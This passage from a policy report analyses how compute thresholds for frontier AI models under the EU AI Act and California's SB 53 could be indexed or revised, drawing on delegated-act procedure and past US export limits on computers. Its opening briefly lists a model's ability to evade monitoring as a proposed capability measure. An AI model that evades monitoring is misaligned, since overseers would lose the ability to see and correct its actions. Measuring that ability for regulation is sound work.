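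Besides pretraining loss, Kaplan would measure overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies and check the results for models the public cannot use.

The first of these measures could serve directly as a designation threshold, but it is imprecise. On the index published by Epoch AI, the best scores rose from 147.1 for o3 in April 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, or about 13 points a year. The uncertainty range for GPT-5.3 Codex runs from 153.7 to 159.7, a width equal to more than five months of progress at that rate. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1, so a threshold of 155 would have designated it by only 0.1 points, far less than the uncertainty. Epoch AI's and Anthropic's versions of the index also differ by about two points in their scores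 for o3.

Training compute is still the better trigger for duties that begin before training, such as securing the model against theft, because developers know it in advance. Regulators could later use a capability score to designate models like o3 that a compute or perplexity threshold missed.

### How far the GDP index carries over

GDP is a good index for bank thresholds partly because a government statistics office, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, compiles it for many purposes, and no single bank can do much to change it. No official statistic exists for the growth of training compute or for algorithmic efficiency. Researchers estimate both, often without the developers' figures.

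These estimates can be badly wrong. According to IT之家, McCandlish says outsiders generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used. An index that included those overestimates would have raised the threshold too far. If a legal threshold depended on developers' own figures, a company just above it would benefit from any figure that made the largest runs look larger or efficiency gains look smaller.

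The AI Act requires providers to record their training compute in technical documentation that the AI Office can request. The Office could use these records to calculate how fast the largest training runs are growing and publish only that rate, though the records would not cover models that developers keep out of the EU. An official efficiency index would be harder to produce. Only the largest companies can afford to repeat big training runs with old and new methods, so the regulator would have to rely on tests by the companies whose duties depended on the result.

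AI also changes so fast that ordinary errors in growth estimates have large effects. If the Fed's GDP growth figure is wrong by half a percentage point, its coefficients are wrong by about 0.5%. Using an annual growth factor of 5.3 instead of 4.2 for compute makes the threshold 26% higher after one year and more than three times as high after five. For efficiency, using 2.8 instead of 1.9 makes a sevenfold difference after five years.

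Writing a growth rate into the law would remove the dependence on company data, but the rate could soon be out of date. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times as fast in 2026, so a rate based on the previous three years would have been wrong. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not get much larger.

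Hardware price-performance comes closest to GDP as an index. Many companies rent out computing power at published prices, so a statistics office could track the cost of a standard amount of compute as it does other prices. The index would also change by tens of per cent a year instead of several-fold. But it measures what a developer can afford, so it is suitable for exempting small developers but much less so for deciding which models are dangerous.

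## Changing the threshold by official decision

Indexing changes a threshold on dates that legislators set in advance. The EU and California instead rely on officials to notice when a threshold is out of date. Officials can consider evidence that no formula includes, such as safety test results, but the threshold stays the same until they make a decision.

### What the AI Act allows

Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them if its training compute exceeds a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

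In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission reads the definition as relative. It expects the required level of capability to change over time and rejects a fixed level. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on its own reading.

The Commission can bring the number back into line with the definition by adopting a delegated act, a measure that amends parts of a law within limits set by Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments). Under Article 51(3), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission "shall" do this "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, so it has a duty to act but no deadline. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission (2025) says it can change the threshold but mentions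 no review date, while it says it must review the list of high-risk uses of AI every year.

In 2015 the EU's General Court ruled, in a case brought by Sweden, that the Commission had broken the law by failing to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals, which were due by December 2013. Because there is no deadline for updating the compute threshold, a government that sued over it would first have to prove that an update had become necessary.

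The Commission can raise or lower the threshold. Raising it fits the relative definition if models just above 10^25 FLOP have fallen behind the best ones. Lowering it fits if models trained with less compute have caught up, for example through distillation or better training methods.

Replacing the compute test would be harder. Article 51(3) allows the Commission to amend thresholds and "supplement" benchmarks and indicators by delegated act, but under the EU treaties a delegated act cannot change the essential elements of a law. The Commission could clearly add a capability score alongside the compute threshold. If it replaced the compute threshold with perplexity, a developer might well challenge the decision. It is less certain whether the Commission could adopt a relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. That would still be an amount of compute,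 but the number would depend on one developer's decisions.

Raising the compute threshold alone would be risky because of a gap in the notification rules. A model with high-impact capabilities belongs to the systemic-risk class whatever its training compute. But under the European Commission's guidelines, for now, a provider has to notify the Commission only if the model exceeds a compute threshold (there is a separate one for modified models). If the Commission raised the main threshold to 10^26 FLOP and changed nothing else, a developer with a 5 × 10^25 FLOP model that matched the best in the world would still have all the other duties, but would not have to tell the Commission that the model qualified. Several of this year's Claude models could be in that position. The Commission could close the gap by adding capability benchmarks in the same delegated act that raised the threshold.

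### From draft to law

Article 97 sets out the procedure for a delegated act, and normal EU practice adds a few steps.

1. The Commission drafts the act. The law's preamble asks the AI Office to involve scientists, industry and civil society.
2. The Commission consults experts from every member state. The AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, also discusses draft delegated acts, according to the European Commission. The public usually has four weeks to comment.
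3. The Commission adopts the act and sends it to Parliament and the Council at the same time.
4. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. They can block the act but cannot change the number in it.
5. If neither objects, the Commission publishes the act and it enters into force. This can happen sooner if both confirm that they will not object.

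Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time. Acts already in force would remain valid, so revocation would freeze the threshold at its latest value instead of restoring 10^25. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

The table gives rough estimates of how long it takes to change the threshold once the Commission has decided what change to make. The length of the objection period is the only figure set by law.

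| Step | Fast (months) | Slow (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 1 | 3 |
| Consultation and public comment | 1 | 2 |
| Translation and adoption | 0.5 | 1 |
| Objection period | 3 | 6 |
| Publication and entry into force | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Total** | **6** | **13** |
| Growth of the largest run, at fivefold a year | 2.2× | 5.7× |

Changing the threshold therefore realistically takes at least six months, unless Parliament and the Council both clear the act early. The size of the largest training run more than doubles in that time.

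Suppose the largest run is 10^27 FLOP and officials want the threshold to be 10% of that. If they write 10^26 into the draft, the threshold will be only about 4.5% of the largest run when it takes effect, and 2% six months later. To stay near 10% over those six months, they would have to write about 3.3 × 10^26, which would start at 15% of the largest run and fall to 7%. Officials who revise the number by decision therefore still have to forecast growth, much like the designers of an index.

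Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold every six months, which they calculate requires an allowance for twofold growth. That covers the time between reviews but not the procedure for changing the threshold. If the procedure takes another six months, the allowance at the end of the period has to be fivefold. The Commission would also have to start drafting the next act as soon as the last one took effect.

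The Commission could save work by scheduling several threshold increases in a single act. For example, the act could set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP from one date, 2 × 10^26 six months later and 4 × 10^26 six months after that. The Commission could amend the later increases if growth slowed. Article 51(3) does not obviously rule out such an act, though no one has tested this.

Erben and colleagues also suggest an emergency procedure for sudden breakthroughs, which Article 97 lacks. If a new method made much smaller models dangerous, the Commission would have to designate them one by one until a lower threshold took effect.

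### Calls for an update since 2025

The French government asked for a new threshold in a document dated 20 January 2025. According to *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025), it wanted the change by 2 August, when the duties for model providers began to apply. That left just over six months, barely enough for a delegated act even if the Commission had started at once.

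The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 left the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, since guidelines cannot amend a law. They also included a separate marker for general-purpose models of any kind. The Commission proposed 10^22 FLOP for this marker in its April consultation and had raised it to 10^23 by July, because the examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits. It could make this change in under three months because the marker is only an indication in a non-binding document.

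At the end of that month, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans at an AI Board meeting on 18 September. The Board's published list of meetings shows none in September, and the Board next met on 24 October.

In October the Commission's research centre announced a collection of six studies by outside experts (European Commission, 2025). In one of them, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. The 15 experts behind the collection had finished their work in June, before the guidelines came out.

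An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the note gave lower priority to criteria for systemic risk. If those criteria include capability benchmarks, this order is unfortunate, because raising the threshold without adding benchmarks would widen the notification gap.

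*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The article forecast that tens of models would pass the threshold in the following months.

The EU then amended the AI Act itself and could have changed the number without a delegated act. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and changed many other provisions, but it did not change Article 51. Enforcement therefore began six days later with the 2023 number. This fits Bertuzzi's report a year earlier that the Commission preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider simplification of digital rules.

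The AI Board met again in September and November 2026. On 16 November the AI Office presented a review of technological developments to the Act's Advisory Forum, which includes business and civil society. The review covered AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Such a review could support changing the threshold, but by early December the Commission had not announced a delegated act to do so.

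Almost 23 months have passed since the French request. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training run would have grown about 20-fold in that time, twice the increase that Erben and colleagues recommended. The Commission has yet to decide what it wants, which explains more of the delay than the Article 97 procedure, since the Commission could have completed that procedure three times in the same period.

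### Raising the number

Erben and colleagues argue that 10^25 FLOP covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They would use the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that the regulator can examine each one properly. They forecast that between a few dozen and about two thousand models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by August 2026, a range too wide to establish how urgent the problem was.

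A threshold of 10^26 would meet their target only briefly. Kumar and Manning forecast that 24 models will exceed it by the end of 2026 and 47 by the end of 2027. The experts expected the number to keep rising about as fast as training compute. If the Commission had adopted 10^26 in October 2025 and raised it four- to fivefold a year, the threshold would now be around 5 or 6 × 10^26.

The argument from staffing depends on the number of models per evaluator. The Commission began enforcement with 36 people in its evaluation unit (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). With 77 models above 10^25 FLOP, Kumar and Manning's median for the end of this year, each person would have about two models to evaluate, compared with two models for every three people if there were 24 models.

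The Digital Omnibus has added to the AI Office's work, which now includes supervising many AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, as well as AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. The law requires the Office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. A staff shortage is a reason to examine fewer models closely, but a weaker reason to release the other models from security and incident-reporting duties, which take less of the Office's time.

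France and Germany also hope a higher threshold will ease the burden on local companies, Bertuzzi reported in July 2025. The threshold directly affects Mistral AI, France's leading AI developer. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists Mistral's Large 2 among the models above 10^25 FLOP, based on Epoch AI's estimates. Large 2 used less than 10^26 FLOP, so raising the threshold tenfold would remove the presumption for it, while the largest models from OpenAI and xAI would stay above the threshold.

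The two governments and the outside experts therefore support the same change for different reasons. Relief for local companies may be good industrial policy, but Article 51(3) allows the threshold to be changed so that it reflects the state of the art, and the Commission would have to justify a new number on that basis.

It would also need evidence that the models a higher threshold would exclude were safe enough. Erben and colleagues sensibly propose that the regulator raise the threshold if evaluations of models in the class consistently find minimal risk. The AI Office had little such evidence in 2025 because it had no power to enforce the rules. It has had that power since August 2026, so a decision in 2027 could be based on test results.

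### Lowering or keeping it

The argument for lowering the threshold is that better methods make models below it more capable. Erben and colleagues accept this but would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because doing so would bring old models into the systemic-risk class. They would rather use other regulatory tools as capabilities spread to smaller models. They also point out that nobody has good measurements of efficiency at the frontier, because the experiments cost too much, and suggest that regulators could fund some experiments themselves.

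Lowering the threshold would require more notice than raising it. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets the threshold. If the threshold fell during a training run, a small developer might have to prepare evaluations and security measures it had not budgeted for. The Commission could avoid this by applying the lower threshold only to runs that start after a certain date.

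Anthropic's recommendation that American laws use 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26 in effect supports the EU's current threshold. The company expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation more credible than one that would burden only its rivals.

Keeping the number also makes the law more predictable. Companies have planned around 10^25 FLOP since 2023, and Bertuzzi describes the threshold as an early test of how well the Act combines adaptability with legal certainty. But officials might change the number at any time, so it gives less certainty than its stability so far suggests. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators publish a non-binding range for future thresholds, so that developers can plan training runs of two to six months without surprises.

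The Act already limits the effect of a threshold that is too low by letting a provider argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. According to Bertuzzi, experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported combining a revised threshold with a rebuttal mechanism.

Under the existing procedure, the guidelines require the provider to prove its case, for example with actual or forecast benchmark results that show the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. Safeguards do not count, because a model that needs them still poses the risk. The provider has to comply with the duties until the Commission accepts its arguments, and must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

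A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and ordinary benchmark scores should have a good case for an exception today. The law treats such cases as exceptional, but they become more common the longer the threshold stays fixed. Kumar and Manning forecast that 48 new models will exceed 10^25 FLOP in 2028, with only about 15 of them within a factor of ten of the largest training run. If the providers of the other 33 all asked for an exception, the AI Office would have to decide almost three cases a month. Raising the threshold would settle most of these cases without individual review.

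The procedure also does not help the provider of a model that was advanced when the provider notified the Commission but has since fallen behind. A provider can ask for reassessment after six months if the Commission designated the model by individual decision. The guidelines describe no equivalent for models that entered the class by exceeding the compute threshold.

### Replacing or supplementing compute

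Some critics object to using compute as the measure. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, criticises thresholds based on compute alone as a departure from the Act's original, technology-neutral approach, which focused on how people use AI systems. A February 2025 LexisNexis summary lists efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning as developments that weaken the link between compute and capability.

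There is less agreement on what should replace the compute threshold. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, supports using compute for now but asks for an alternative based on capabilities. It acknowledges that benchmarks do not yet offer legal certainty, because models soon reach the top scores and there is no standard method. A threshold set at a fixed benchmark score would therefore also need updating, possibly as often as the compute threshold.

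CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes another study from the Commission's research centre, which proposes using a model's reach, or number of users, as an indicator of systemic risk. The Act already lists reach among the criteria for designating individual models. Reach measures economic dependence better than compute does, but a developer does not know the number of users before release, so reach cannot trigger duties that should begin before training.

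### California's yearly review

Unlike the AI Act, California's SB 53 sets a date for reviewing its definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must assess them and recommend changes so that "frontier model", now defined by a threshold of 10^26 operations, continues to mean a model at the frontier. It must also review the definition of "large frontier developer", which includes the $500 million revenue test.

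Under the law's criteria for these recommendations, a developer should be able to tell before training whether the law will apply, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check the result. These three criteria favour compute over capability scores, which developers learn only after training. The department must also consult academics, industry and the open-source community, and consider thresholds in federal law and international standards.

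Under SB 53, however, the department can only recommend changes, and a new threshold requires a new law. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency set a new compute threshold by regulation from 2027. A bill that passes in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the first report is due. The largest training run would have grown another fivefold by then.

The Federal Reserve's long-delayed review of its bank coefficients suggests that a yearly report is still worth having. Even if legislators ignore a specific published recommendation, the public can see that they haven't acted on it. When legislators do act, they may make one large change, as Congress did in 2018 when it raised a bank threshold fivefold. Developers would find that harder to plan for than regular small steps.

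The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, but nothing requires it to review the number by a set date. California's reviewers have a deadline but cannot change the threshold themselves. Both governments could let officials change the threshold without a new law and require them, by a deadline each year, to adopt a new number or publish their reasons for keeping the old one.

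### Export limits on computers

The United States has repeatedly revised the computing thresholds it used to restrict exports of fast computers, which foreign governments could use to design nuclear weapons or break codes. These thresholds measured a machine's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), rather than the total operations in a training run. In 1994 the government raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS.

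In 1995 the Clinton administration divided countries into four groups with different limits for computer exports. The table shows the computer speed above which American companies needed a licence to sell to civilian buyers in the group that included China, India and Russia.

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
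| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in just over six years, an average of about 70% a year. It less than doubled in the first three years and nine months, then rose 15-fold in the next two and a half years. In July 1999 the administration promised to review the limits every six months, and the next three increases followed at intervals of five to seven months. This is the best evidence that a twice-yearly review like the one Erben and colleagues propose can work, although the computer industry was growing far more slowly then than AI training runs are now.

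Congress slowed part of the process. A 1997 law required companies to notify the government before exporting any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the same group of countries. The president could raise that threshold, but the increase took effect only 180 days after a report to Congress. By 1999, personal computers such as Apple's Power Mac G4 were becoming fast enough for the controls to matter. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

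The American wait was 180 days, in which a quantity growing 70% a year rises about 30%. The quantity an AI threshold measures rises 50% in the three months that Parliament and the Council have to object, so the EU's threshold becomes more out of date despite the shorter wait.

Computer makers lobbied for higher limits, and every change in the table was an increase. Lobbying may not have caused the increases, since hardware was improving quickly and foreign buyers could often get similar machines elsewhere. But the evidence used to justify them was sometimes weak. The 1995 decision relied heavily on a study by Stanford University researchers, who concluded that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would soon be too common to control. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 1998 that the study had little evidence for this. It also criticised the government for not assessing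 how countries of concern might use the faster machines.

When the AI Office has too few staff for the number of models, whether it can control them is also a separate question from whether they are dangerous. If the Commission raises its threshold because 36 people cannot evaluate 77 models, it should still assess what the models that fall below the new threshold could do.

Regularly raising the limit also could not fix a measure that no longer worked. In 2000 the General Accounting Office concluded that MTOPS was no longer a valid basis for the controls, because buyers could link many unrestricted computers into one powerful system. The government raised the limit twice more before adopting a different measure of speed in 2006. Developers who use distillation and post-training to get high capability from small training runs could create a similar problem for compute thresholds, and changing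 the number alone would not solve it.
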